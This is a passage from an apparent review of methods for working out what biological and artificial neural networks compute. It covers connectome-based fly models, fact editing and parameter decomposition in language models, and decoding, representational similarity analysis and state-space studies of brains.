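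The model needed both the full wiring and training on the task to predict well. When it had the full wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, it still predicted preferences for light or dark but predicted direction preferences poorly. Its predictions were also poor when it was trained on the task but had only a coarse map of which cell types connect to which.

Even together, they did not always determine how a cell would behave. One of the T4 subtypes prefers upward motion in the fly, but in the 50 networks its cells preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. The average error on the motion task was 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the networks with the correct preference performed best, but only slightly. A recording from that cell type would have been enough to choose between the first two groups, and would also have determined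 the light or dark preferences of two of its input cell types.

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method worked partly because few of the possible connections between the fly's neurons exist, and they tested this on artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They copied each network's wiring into a new network and trained the copy on the same task. The typical correlation between matching units in the two networks was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections were present and 0.38 when 80% were. If the copy also received rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

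Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the same problem in theory, using pairs of networks with identical wiring but different cell properties. They found that wiring and task together often do not determine the activity, but that adding recordings from a small subset of the neurons can. The method fails if the wiring is unknown. They also found that the number of recorded neurons needed depends on how many dimensions the network's activity has rather than on the size of the network. This is encouraging for large brains if their activity has few dimensions, but the prefrontal recordings described earlier suggest that the number of dimensions varies between areas and tasks.

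In the fly experiment, the investigators already knew that the circuit detects motion. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tried something harder, inferring a function from the wiring. He used the connections of six cell types in the same part of the fly to work out their receptive fields, and proposed that the cells signal the local orientation of an image as part of a circuit for seeing form. These are predictions for experimenters to test. They also rely on what is known about orientation tuning in the visual systems of other animals, and the shading network described earlier shows that such tuning can serve more than one purpose.

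### Changing one fact in a language model

Artificial networks allow a more direct test of whether researchers have found where a piece of knowledge is stored. If they have, they should be able to change it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tried this with facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first used a method called causal tracing to find where a language model retrieves a fact. The researchers gave the model a prompt like "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saved all its internal activity. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the words "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer produced "Paris". Finally, they repeated the noisy run, restored the saved activity at one layer and one word, and measured how far "Paris" recovered. In the middle of the network, restoring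 activity had the largest effect at the last word of the subject, in layers that process each word's activity separately.

Meng and colleagues treated one weight matrix in such a layer, the table of weights from one set of units to the next, as an associative memory. The activity for "Eiffel Tower" is a key, k, and the matrix W turns it into a value that leads to "Paris". To make the matrix return a new value, v, they added a correction. Leaving out a factor that protects other common keys, the new matrix is

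W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k).

The correction is *rank-one*, meaning that each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, like the products from one pattern in the four-unit memory. It usually changes every weight in the matrix. Suppose one output unit has weights of (2, 0) and the key is (1, 1), so the output is 2. To raise it to 6, the correction adds 2 to both weights, making them (4, 2). The output for a perpendicular key, (1, −1), stays at 2, but the output for (1, 0), which overlaps with the edited key, rises from 2 to 4.

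The edits usually worked, even when Meng and colleagues reworded the prompt, and most related facts stayed the same. This seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They measured the tracing effect for many facts at each layer of a language model, then edited the same facts at each layer and compared the tracing effects with the success of the edits. The tracing results barely predicted where an edit would succeed. Success depended heavily on which layer was edited, but some layers were better to edit than others regardless of what tracing had found for a given fact.

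Information about the Eiffel Tower passes through many layers on its way to the output, so a strong enough correction in any of several places can make the model answer "Rome". Similarly, an engineer can silence a radio by cutting the power or unplugging the loudspeaker, but neither shows where the tuning happens. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the edited weights can control the answer, but not that they stored the original fact.

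Fact editing is also relevant to the dispute about beliefs, because researchers can often change one piece of knowledge in a distributed network and leave most of the rest intact. But they do this by adding a new association that overrides the old one, so they don't need to find or understand the old one.

### Splitting weights into parts

Since 2025, several groups have tried to read the weights themselves by splitting them into simpler parts, an approach called *parameter decomposition*. The main difficulty is that the same weights can be split in many ways. Suppose that the units in the four-unit memory also connect to themselves, each with a weight of 2, as the learning rule would give (1 + 1). The full matrix then splits exactly in two different ways:

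W = ppᵀ + qqᵀ = 2aaᵀ + 2bbᵀ,

where a = (1, 0, 0, −1) and b = (0, 1, −1, 0). In the first version, each part is a memory. In the second, one part makes units 1 and 4 opposite and the other does the same for units 2 and 3. Both are correct as arithmetic.

One way to choose between the two versions is to count the parts that contribute for each input. When the input is p, the part for q in the first version contributes nothing, because the two patterns are perpendicular. In the second version, both parts contribute. If the network only ever receives p and q, the first version gives a shorter account of what happens on each input. But if its usual inputs were a and b, the second version would be shorter, so the choice depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

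Braun and colleagues introduced a method based on this idea in 2025. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called it impractical because it needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Their replacement needed less computation and was better at recovering known mechanisms in toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

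Their method splits each matrix into rank-one pieces and trains the pieces to meet four requirements:

- together they add up to the original weights;
- as few as possible are needed for any one input;
- the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination without changing the output;
- each piece is as simple as possible.

The third requirement catches pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would wrongly count both as irrelevant. Removing either one alone shows that it has an effect. There are too many combinations to try them all, so during training the method removes pieces partly at random and partly by searching for the removals that do the most damage. A second network, trained at the same time, estimates which pieces each input needs.

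The language model ended up with about 10,000 working pieces, of which an average of 205, or about 2%, mattered at any one position in a text. Many were active on recognisable kinds of text. In the attention layers, which move information between words, individual pieces often spread across several heads, the layers' built-in subdivisions. One pair of pieces detects the word "it" followed by a form of "to be". Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model's weights by hand, which changed how it predicts words about emotions. They present this as a proof of concept.

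To find out how much of the model's behaviour the pieces capture, they measured its prediction error with different pieces removed. They also matched each result to the point in training when the model's error was equally large.

| Version of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
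| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

The errors in the last row look close to the original model's, but the original model had reached that level after about a tenth of its training. The pieces identified as necessary therefore account for what the model learned early and miss much of what it learned later. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for replacing only one layer of the much larger GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes activity instead of weights. The two models are too different for this comparison to be strong evidence that either method is better.

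The third requirement was only partly met. After a 20-step search for harmful removals, the output differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure for comparing two sets of predictions, where 0 means they are identical. After 160 steps, the difference was 25. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore still changes the output a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but they do not regard the decomposition as robust at that level.

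Decomposing weights still takes a lot of computing, and two newer methods reduce this in different ways. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that a chosen set of inputs uses, which takes much less computing. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits activity and weights together, so that each piece of a matrix reads one recognisable feature of the activity and writes another. This yielded editable pieces in Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. Tying the pieces to features helps to choose among the many possible splits, but any mistake in identifying the features carries over into the account of the weights.

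### Training networks with few connections

Another option is to train a network whose weights are easier to read. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most weights had to be exactly zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so an investigator can trace what feeds it and what it affects.

They tested the models on simple tasks in computer code, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its performance. The circuits that remained were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuits were sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

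In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), researchers went further and tried to explain single weights. They could explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models one at a time, far more than in a dense model. They also counted the zeros as interpretable. This is fair in a network trained to have few connections, because a zero there means that two units do not interact directly, whereas in the four-unit memory it meant that two memories had cancelled out. But the share of all weights that have an explanation is a misleading measure of such a model, because nearly all its weights are zeros.

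The main drawback is that a sparse model can need hundreds of times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, because ordinary computer chips gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix. This currently rules out building the largest models this way. Training also pushed the sparse models towards small circuits, so a dense model may do the same task differently.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps, which they call bridges, that translate activity between the two models at each layer. A computation can begin in one model and continue in the other with good results. This could let researchers study a mechanism in the sparse model and test its counterpart in the dense one. But the bridges only have to preserve the activity passed between layers, so the weights that produce it could still work differently in the two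 models.

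## Which methods read a population without assuming what its units mean?

Most investigators still start from activity rather than weights, whether they study brains or artificial networks. Because the tuning of one unit can mislead, several of their methods analyze the whole activity pattern. Decoding recovers a chosen variable from the patterns, representational similarity analysis compares the distances between them, and state-space analysis tracks how they change over time. None of these methods requires knowing what a single unit represents, although each makes other assumptions.

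### Decoding

To decode a variable, an experimenter records activity patterns for many known inputs, fits a readout to some of them and tests it on the rest. Testing on new patterns is essential because, with 1,000 units and only 50 patterns, a weighted sum can nearly always reproduce the labels it was fitted to, even if the experimenter assigned them at random.

Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex*, used a very simple readout. They showed six people faces, houses, cats, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled images while scanning them with functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They then analyzed the voxels on the underside of the temporal lobe whose responses differed between categories.

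They split each person's data into even-numbered and odd-numbered runs and calculated the pattern for each category in each half. If the patterns carry information about category, the even-run pattern for chairs should correlate more strongly with the odd-run pattern for chairs than with the odd-run pattern for shoes. This was true in 96% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

To test whether that result came from a few voxels that each respond strongly to one category, Haxby and colleagues took every pair of categories and removed all the voxels that responded most strongly to either one. Accuracy fell only to 94%. Using only patterns from the small region that responded most to faces, they still identified the category 83% of the time and beat chance for everything except shoes. In data from an earlier study, patterns for photographs also matched patterns for line drawings of the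 same category, so simple properties like average brightness are unlikely to explain the result.

Haxby and colleagues concluded that representations of faces and objects in this cortex are widely distributed and overlapping. The evidence is strong for voxels but weaker for neurons, because each voxel averages over many cells. A region full of specialised cells, mixed in proportions that vary from place to place, could produce similar patterns. The study also left open how brain damage can impair only face recognition, even though almost all of this cortex seems to carry information about several categories.

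In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell applied the same kind of analysis to an artificial network. They trained it on six categories of photographs from an earlier brain-imaging study and analysed the activity patterns in its object-encoding layer. The results agreed with those of Haxby and colleagues, but also with those of a 2002 study that had seemed to contradict Haxby and colleagues' results. If one layer can produce both sets of results, neither set is enough to establish the theory that researchers based on it.

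Researchers now routinely fit readouts, usually called probes, to the layers of language models and image networks. The results depend on the kind of readout. In the dense code for eight objects, no weighted sum with a threshold could pick out the key, spoon, cat and crab as a group, but a readout with a hidden layer could learn to. Its success would show only that the patterns distinguish the objects, not that the network has grouped them.

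### Is a decodable variable a code for the brain?

The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks the problem is more fundamental than the choice of readout. His article *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) argues against basing theories of the brain on neural coding. *Commentary on Brette* quotes his complaint that neural coding is "disconnected from the causal structure of the brain".

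In *On the notion of information in neuroscience*, a post on his website, Brette compares a temperature-sensitive neuron to a thermometer with no scale. The height of the liquid carries as much information about temperature, in the technical sense, as a reading in degrees, but someone who doesn't know how height relates to temperature can learn almost nothing from it. Experimenters can decode the angle of a bar from a cell's firing rate because they have measured the cell's tuning curve, which the animal has no access to. The same number of spikes could also come from a bar at another angle with higher contrast, or from something that isn't a bar.

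In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) make a related point about imaging studies like the one by Haxby and colleagues. They argue that being able to decode information from neural activity is not strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They call the inference they reject the decoder's dictum.

Marr's contrast between decimal and binary numbers gives a simple example. Three units represent a number from 0 to 7 in binary, and an experimenter fits a readout with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The readout is correct for all eight numbers. For the pattern 101, it gives 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. Yet no unit's activity is proportional to the number, and the network may never compute this sum. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a similar simulation, in which decoding worked between decimal features and a binary code. Such decoding requires only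 a systematic mapping between the two schemes.

Brette's objection seems too strong if it means that brains do no decoding. A later neuron can respond usefully to a firing rate without access to a tuning curve, because learning or evolution can adjust its weights until its response is useful. In *Decoding the brain*, Mathis, Perez Rotondo and colleagues describe brain areas as encoding features of the body and its surroundings so that other areas can decode them. But when researchers decode information from neural activity, they show only that a certain kind of readout could extract it. Further experiments are needed to find out whether the brain does so.

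### Comparing distances instead of units

A decoder also needs a variable that the experimenter has to think of in advance, whereas representational similarity analysis needs only a set of inputs. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) presents the method as a way to test a model against a brain without deciding which unit of the model corresponds to which neuron or voxel, as one would normally have to do. The neurons of two brains cannot be matched exactly, because individuals have different numbers of them.

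The method avoids the problem by comparing patterns only within each system. The experimenter presents the same inputs to both systems, calculates the distance between every pair of patterns in each, and compares the two tables of distances.

In an example network with two units, inputs A, B and C evoke the patterns (0,0), (3,0) and (0,4). The last column shows these patterns after the 37° rotation from the earlier colour example.

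| Input | Original pattern | Rotated pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (3, 0) | (2.4, 1.8) |
| C | (0, 4) | (−2.4, 3.2) |

In the original network, A and B are 3 apart, A and C are 4 apart, and B and C are √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart. The rotation changes each unit's tuning, as it did in the colour example, but the distances are still 3, 4 and 5. For example, B and C now differ by 4.8 in one unit and 1.4 in the other, and √(4.8² + 1.4²) = 5.

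This invariance lets an experimenter compare systems whose units have nothing in common, such as a monkey's neurons, a person's voxels and a layer of an artificial network. The full set of distances also fixes the arrangement of the points, except for shifts, rotations and reflections, which don't affect which groups of points a weighted sum with a threshold can separate. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* therefore describes the distance table as a generalisation of linear decoding that captures the information available to any linear readout.

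The table doesn't show which units carry a distinction, so it hides any special role for the units' own axes. It also doesn't show what happens to the patterns next. Two networks could both have the original patterns, while one passes on only the activity of unit 1 and so detects B, and the other passes on only the activity of unit 2 and so detects C. Their distance tables would be identical, although the networks do different jobs.

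The choice of distance also matters. The example uses straight-line distance, but many studies use 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two patterns across units. Calculating r involves subtracting each pattern's average over the units. A rotation can change that average, so it can also change 1 − r.

### The same distances in monkeys and people

In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues applied the method to monkeys and humans, with a different kind of recording for each. They used 92 colour images of isolated objects, including faces, body parts, animals, fruit and tools. The monkey data came from an earlier experiment that recorded 674 neurons, one at a time, in two animals. The human data came from scans of four people, with 316 voxels from each.

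Each table contained 4,186 distances, one for every pair of images, and the correlation between the two tables was 0.49. In both species the images fell into two main clusters, animate and inanimate, with faces and bodies forming smaller clusters among the animate ones. Human and animal faces grouped together despite looking quite different. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had not given the analysis any of these category labels.

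A correlation between two tables can have several causes, so they also checked smaller sets of images. The match between species was 0.51 among animate objects and 0.20 among inanimate ones, so the clusters alone did not produce it. They detected no match among human faces. The species differed most in how they represented an eggplant and the back of a person's head, the only two images that the human subjects had described as ambiguous.

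The study included several computational models, from the raw pixels to models of the primary visual cortex and intermediate visual areas. None produced the category clusters. Researchers have since used the same comparison to judge trained networks against the brain. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) note in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that the method can also compare successive stages of processing within one brain or model, which lets investigators see which distinctions a network adds or discards from layer to layer.

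In the human scans, early visual cortex showed almost no division between animate and inanimate objects, yet its distance table had a correlation of 0.38 with that of the later area. Images with similar shapes were close together in both tables. A moderate correlation between a network's distance table and a brain area's may therefore come from something as simple as shape, even if the network lacks the distinction that dominates the brain area.

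### Following activity through time

The methods so far treat each pattern as a snapshot. State-space analysis treats the changing pattern as a moving point, whose path is called a *trajectory*. Nobody can picture a path through a thousand dimensions, so the first step is to reduce the number of dimensions. The usual tool is *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which the patterns vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

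Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) used this approach in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* to study how a brain ignores irrelevant information. Two monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue told them whether to report the main direction of movement or the main colour, so the same dots could require different answers. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. They did well, and the irrelevant property had only a weak effect on their choices.

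Single cells in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements, responded to mixtures of motion, colour, cue and choice. Mante and colleagues combined 1,402 recordings, most of them made at different times, and kept the first 12 principal components. Within those, they used regression to find four perpendicular axes, one for each variable. This method is not fully neutral, because the investigators chose the variables.

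During each trial, the population's activity moved gradually along the choice axis towards one of two ends. Motion in the dots also pushed it sideways, along the motion axis. This push was about as large when the monkeys were judging colour as when they were judging motion, contrary to the common expectation that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches this area. Strong irrelevant motion pushed the activity further than relevant motion of medium strength, even though it had almost no influence on the choice. The axes also kept their directions when the task changed, which was evidence against two other explanations.

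Mante and colleagues looked for a mechanism that could do this by training an artificial network whose units all connect to one another. The network received noisy motion and colour signals along with the cue, and was trained only to make the right choice. It developed trajectories much like the monkeys', and because its weights were known, they could work out how it made its selection.

With the inputs off, the network had a row of stable states, called a *line attractor*, that ran along the choice axis. An input pushes the activity off this line. For example, a pulse of motion might move it from (0,0) to (1,2), where the first number is its position along the line and the second is its distance from the line. The network's connections then bring the activity back to the line, and the input's effect on the choice depends on where it lands.

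| Cue | Direction of return | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|
| Judge motion | (1, −1) | (3, 0) |
| Judge colour | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) |

In the first case, the return carries the activity further along the line, so the motion counts towards the choice. In the second, it cancels the effect of the pulse. Mante and colleagues describe the return path by a *selection vector* perpendicular to it. In this example, the selection vectors are (1,1) and (2,−1), respectively. The cue changes the selection vector but not the input or the direction of the line attractor.

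This explains how one circuit could both select information and add it up, which cataloguing the tuning of single cells would not have revealed. It is less certain that monkeys do it this way. In one of the two animals, the colour signal looked so much like the choice signal that early filtering remained possible for colour. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted simpler models to the prefrontal responses and found that two mechanisms performed equally well. The cue either changed the internal dynamics, as in the trained network, or subtly changed the inputs.

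A fixed set of axes is also a simplification. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that activity first builds up in a roughly straight line and then rotates. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, handled such changes in a trained network by computing separate principal components for each phase of the task. Their network had to store the rule for several seconds before using it, and reproduced several features of prefrontal recordings, including mixed selectivity and rotation.

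### When the largest signal is not the most important one

Principal components mainly capture whatever makes activity vary most, and large differences dominate a table of distances. Both methods therefore work well if the size of a signal roughly matches its importance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, argue that it often doesn't. They draw on experiments that three of them reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024).

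In the central experiment, a small network received lists of binary numbers and had to answer two yes-or-no questions about each list. The easy question could be answered with a weighted sum of the inputs. The hard one needed several nonlinear steps, and a natural way to start is to add up four of the inputs. After training, the network answered both questions perfectly on lists it had never seen. The researchers then examined the last layer before the output, where the network computed each answer by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of the units' activities.

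Both features mattered equally to the network's behaviour, and the output layer read them in the same way. But the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the layer's activity and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the first few principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. Most single units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one.

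A network with two units can reproduce the effect on distances. Let e and h be the values of an easy and a hard feature, each +1 or −1, and let one unit have activity 3e and the other have activity h. A readout can get either feature perfectly from the sign of one unit, but the first unit has 90% of the variance. Here are the distances between two inputs in this network and in two others that each compute only one of the features.

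| Network | Only h differs | Only e differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes both: (3e, h) | 2 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Computes only e: (3e, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Computes only h: (0, h) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first network does the jobs of both the second and the third, but the first row has a correlation of more than 0.99 with the second row and −0.44 with the third. Someone with only these scores would conclude that the first network does the same job as the second and is unrelated to the third.

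Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. Networks trained on both the easy and the hard question looked very similar to those trained on only the easy one and very different from those trained on only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard question did not look much alike. When there were several questions of each kind, networks trained on hard questions resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy questions about the same inputs.

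### Where the bias comes from

The gap is partly due to the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the activity. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. Features that were more common in the training data, or that came at certain positions in a sequence, also took up more of the activity.

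The rest of the gap arises largely because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To compute the exclusive-or of a and b, it can use one unit that is active only when a alone is 1 and another that is active only when b alone is 1. It can also subtract a unit for "both" from a unit for "at least one of them". The first version gives the inputs 00 and 11 the same activity pattern, while the second gives 01 and 10 the same pattern. Across the four possible inputs, the two networks' tables of distances between patterns have a correlation of −0.79, even though both networks compute the same function. A large network can mix several such solutions, which spreads the feature thinly over many dimensions. Linear features don't vary in this way, because their natural representations are all equivalent up to a linear transformation.

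This affects a common way of scoring models of the brain. Researchers often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as the best score a model could reach, assuming the rest is noise, but some of it may be computation that the two brains carry out in incompatible ways. A model could then reach the supposed maximum by capturing only the easy features that everyone shares. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such dominance by easy features may help explain why very different artificial networks often match brain activity about equally well.

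How far the problem extends to brains is unknown. The evidence from artificial networks is strong, because the experimenters controlled the features and knew that the networks used both. They found similar biases in other kinds of network and with various training methods, and cite work that found them in larger models trained on more natural data. They also stress that the easy features do influence behaviour, so analyses that pick them out are incomplete rather than wrong.

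### Looking for the features that remain

A decoder trained to detect the hard feature would have found it, since the network's own output layer reads it with a weighted sum. But the experimenter would have had to think of that feature first, and the methods that don't require such a guess are the most likely to miss it.

Changing the measure of similarity may help, but Lampinen and colleagues doubt it is enough. Cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the patterns, gave similar biases. Giving every dimension equal weight would create a different problem, because only two of the dimensions in that last layer affected the answers.

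Altering the activity and watching the output can confirm that a feature matters, but investigators usually rely on a biased analysis to choose what to alter. A strong enough change to one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of others and make it look like the only cause.

None of these analyses would read a code that uses homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version for addition could hide 3 and 4 by adding the secret numbers 58 and 71, which gives 61 and 75. Their sum is 136, and anyone who knows the secret numbers can subtract their total, 129, to get 7. Full schemes can carry out any calculation made of additions and multiplications while keeping every intermediate step encrypted. They are too slow for many uses, which may hint that practical constraints push brains and trained networks towards simpler codes.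 But they prove that a system can compute reliably with variables that no simple readout would find.

Lampinen and colleagues emphasise describing behaviour completely above all. In their small network, an investigator who listed both outputs would soon notice that the large, easy signal did not influence one of them, and could then look for what did. But the outputs of a module deep inside a brain or a language model are themselves activity patterns, and researchers may not know which of their properties matter to the rest of the system.

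## How can one find out what a module does when its coding units are unknown?

Finding out what a module does is a circular problem when its coding units are unknown. Many combinations of units could carry the module's code, and an investigator has to know what the module computes to choose the right one. But the investigator would like to use the code to work out what the module computes.

Suppose a module has two units with activities of 7 and 3. If later units add these activities, the module signals 10, and if they take the difference, it signals 4. Recordings of the two units can't distinguish these cases because the activities are the same in both. Robinson avoided this problem because he already knew what the eye-movement circuits were for, and Mante and colleagues did because they had set the monkeys' task themselves. Investigators usually lack such knowledge about a module in the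 middle of the cortex or of a language model.

Researchers can start with the module's function, before they know its coding units. They can infer the function from the module's inputs and outputs. They can also guess a function, train an artificial network to perform it, and compare that network with recordings from the module.

### Working from the boundary

An investigator can work from the module's boundary by finding out what it receives and what it sends on, describing how the output depends on the input, and then asking what job would need that transformation. The inputs have to be well chosen. A module that turns 0 and 0 into 0, and 2 and 2 into 4, could be adding or multiplying. Inputs of 1 and 3 would distinguish the two, because their sum is 4 and their product is 3.

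Suppose it is adding. As with Marr's cash register, that alone doesn't explain why addition is the right thing to compute, so the investigator also has to know what the numbers measure. If one input is the position of an object's image on the retina and the other is the direction in which the eyes point, the sum is the object's direction relative to the head:

head-centred position = retinal position + eye position.

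If the eyes point 20° to the left and an object's image falls 20° to the right of the centre of gaze, the object is straight ahead of the nose. An animal that reaches for things needs to add these two angles, or do something similar, because every eye movement shifts the image even when the object stays still.

The effects of brain damage can support such a guess. Andersen and Zipser (1988) point out in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* that damage to this area in monkeys and people causes errors in reaching for visible targets and difficulty getting around obstacles. Yet the patients are not blind, and their visual fields often test as normal. They seem to have lost the ability to relate what they see to the position of their own bodies. One part of this cortex, area 7a, also contains both of the signals in the equation. Some cells there respond to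 visual stimuli, and others only to the position of the eyes.

This approach depends on interpreting the signals that enter and leave the module. Area 7a suited it because experimenters could control where the image fell and measure where the eyes pointed. If all the neighbouring modules are equally obscure, an investigator may have to start at the senses or the muscles and work inwards. In an artificial network, the equivalent would be to start at the input and output layers.

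### Visual cells that depend on the direction of gaze

The recordings from area 7a did not directly show the answer to the sum. The experimenters kept each monkey's head still and mapped a cell's receptive field with flashes while the monkey looked straight ahead. Then they flashed the stimulus at the same point on the retina while the monkey looked in nine directions. One cell responded strongly when the monkey looked up and to the left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked down and to the right.

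The image of the room also moves across the retina when the eyes turn, and this might have caused the change. To check, the experimenters used prisms that made the monkey turn its eyes without shifting the image of the room. The effect of gaze remained in 11 of the 12 cells they tested. They also mapped complete receptive fields at several eye positions and found that the fields stayed at the same place on the retina. Only the strength of the response changed. Andersen and Zipser therefore described a cell's firing rate as

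A = G(eye position) × W(retinal position),

where W is the cell's ordinary receptive field and G is a *gain*, a multiplier that depends on where the eyes point. In many cells, the gain rose steadily in one direction, like a tilted plane.

Researchers never found a cell in area 7a that signalled an object's position relative to the head regardless of eye position. If area 7a represents that position, many cells have to do it together. Four imaginary cells show how this could work along a horizontal line. Cells 1 and 2 have receptive fields at the centre of gaze, and cells 3 and 4 have fields 20° to the right of it. When the image falls in a cell's field, cells 1 and 3 fire at 20 + e/2 and cells 2 and 4 at 20 − e/2, where e is the eye position in degrees to the right. A readout weights cells 1 to 4 by 1, −1, 1.5 and −0.5 respectively.

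| Eye position | Image on the retina | Activity of cells 1 to 4 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 20, 20, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 20° | 0° | 30, 10, 0, 0 | 20 |
| 0° | 20° | 0, 0, 20, 20 | 20 |
| −20° | 20° | 0, 0, 10, 30 | 0 |

The weighted sum always equals the head-centred position. In the second and third rows, the object is in the same place relative to the head, but entirely different cells are active.

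### A network that learned the same code

To test whether the area computes head-centred position, Andersen and Zipser trained an artificial network to do so and compared its hidden units with the area's cells. The inputs were 100 units with receptive fields spaced 8° apart on a simulated retina, plus four units for eye position. These fed a hidden layer, which fed two or four output units whose activity rose steadily with the object's position relative to the head. The weights started out random, and the back-propagation algorithm adjusted them to reduce the error. Within about 1,000 examples, the error was smaller than the spacing between receptive fields.

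The training did not specify how the hidden units should work, but they developed receptive fields that were large and oddly shaped, as those in area 7a often are. These fields stayed fixed on the retina, while each unit's gain varied roughly linearly with horizontal and vertical eye position.

The match was incomplete. When Andersen and Zipser measured the cells' total activity, including background firing, 78% had planar or largely planar gains. The other 22% typically had gains that peaked at a particular eye position, which the network did not reproduce. Andersen and Zipser suggested that these cells may not take part in the transformation. That may be right, but it also means that the cells that fit the hypothesis worst are not counted as evidence against it.

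The comparison of receptive fields was meant to be qualitative, and the match was imperfect. The most complicated fields in the cortex resembled those of the network before training, and the trained network seldom produced them. An untrained network is therefore an important control, because some of the resemblance between a network and a brain can arise without learning.

The hidden units' behaviour also depended on the choice of output. In some simulations, each output unit responded most strongly to one head-centred position instead of increasing steadily across all of them. The hidden units still had planar gains for total activity, but the balance between background firing and the response to the stimulus changed in a complex way, as it did in 24% of the cells with planar gains. Two other versions of the network reproduced the two more common patterns, found in 28% and 48% of these cells.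 Andersen and Zipser thought the parietal cortex might produce both kinds of output. However, some of this agreement could come from the freedom to choose among several versions of the network to match several groups of cells.

The learning algorithm seems to matter less. Neuroscientists have long doubted that the brain uses back-propagation, so in *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan used reinforcement learning to train a network on the same problem. This network behaved much like the earlier networks and the recorded cells.

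The parietal study is better evidence about function than the shading network described earlier, where only the units' tuning matched. In the parietal case, the effects of brain damage and the available inputs had already suggested that the area computes head-centred position. The match between the network's units and the recorded cells then showed that cells of this unusual kind are a natural way to compute it, but not that later areas read head-centred position from them.

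### Comparing tasks and brain areas on a larger scale

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues applied the same strategy to object recognition. They built many networks with different designs and measured how well each one recognised objects. They then used weighted sums of each network's units to predict how neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex would respond to new images. The networks that recognised objects better tended to predict the neurons better. When they optimised a network for recognition, without fitting its internal weights to neural data, its last layer best predicted the inferotemporal neurons, and a middle layer best predicted neurons in V4, an earlier visual area.

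*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) compared networks with recordings from inferotemporal cortex across thousands of images. The best networks separated object categories as well as the recorded neurons did, despite changes in position, size, pose and background. Their top layers also predicted the neurons' responses better than earlier models had.

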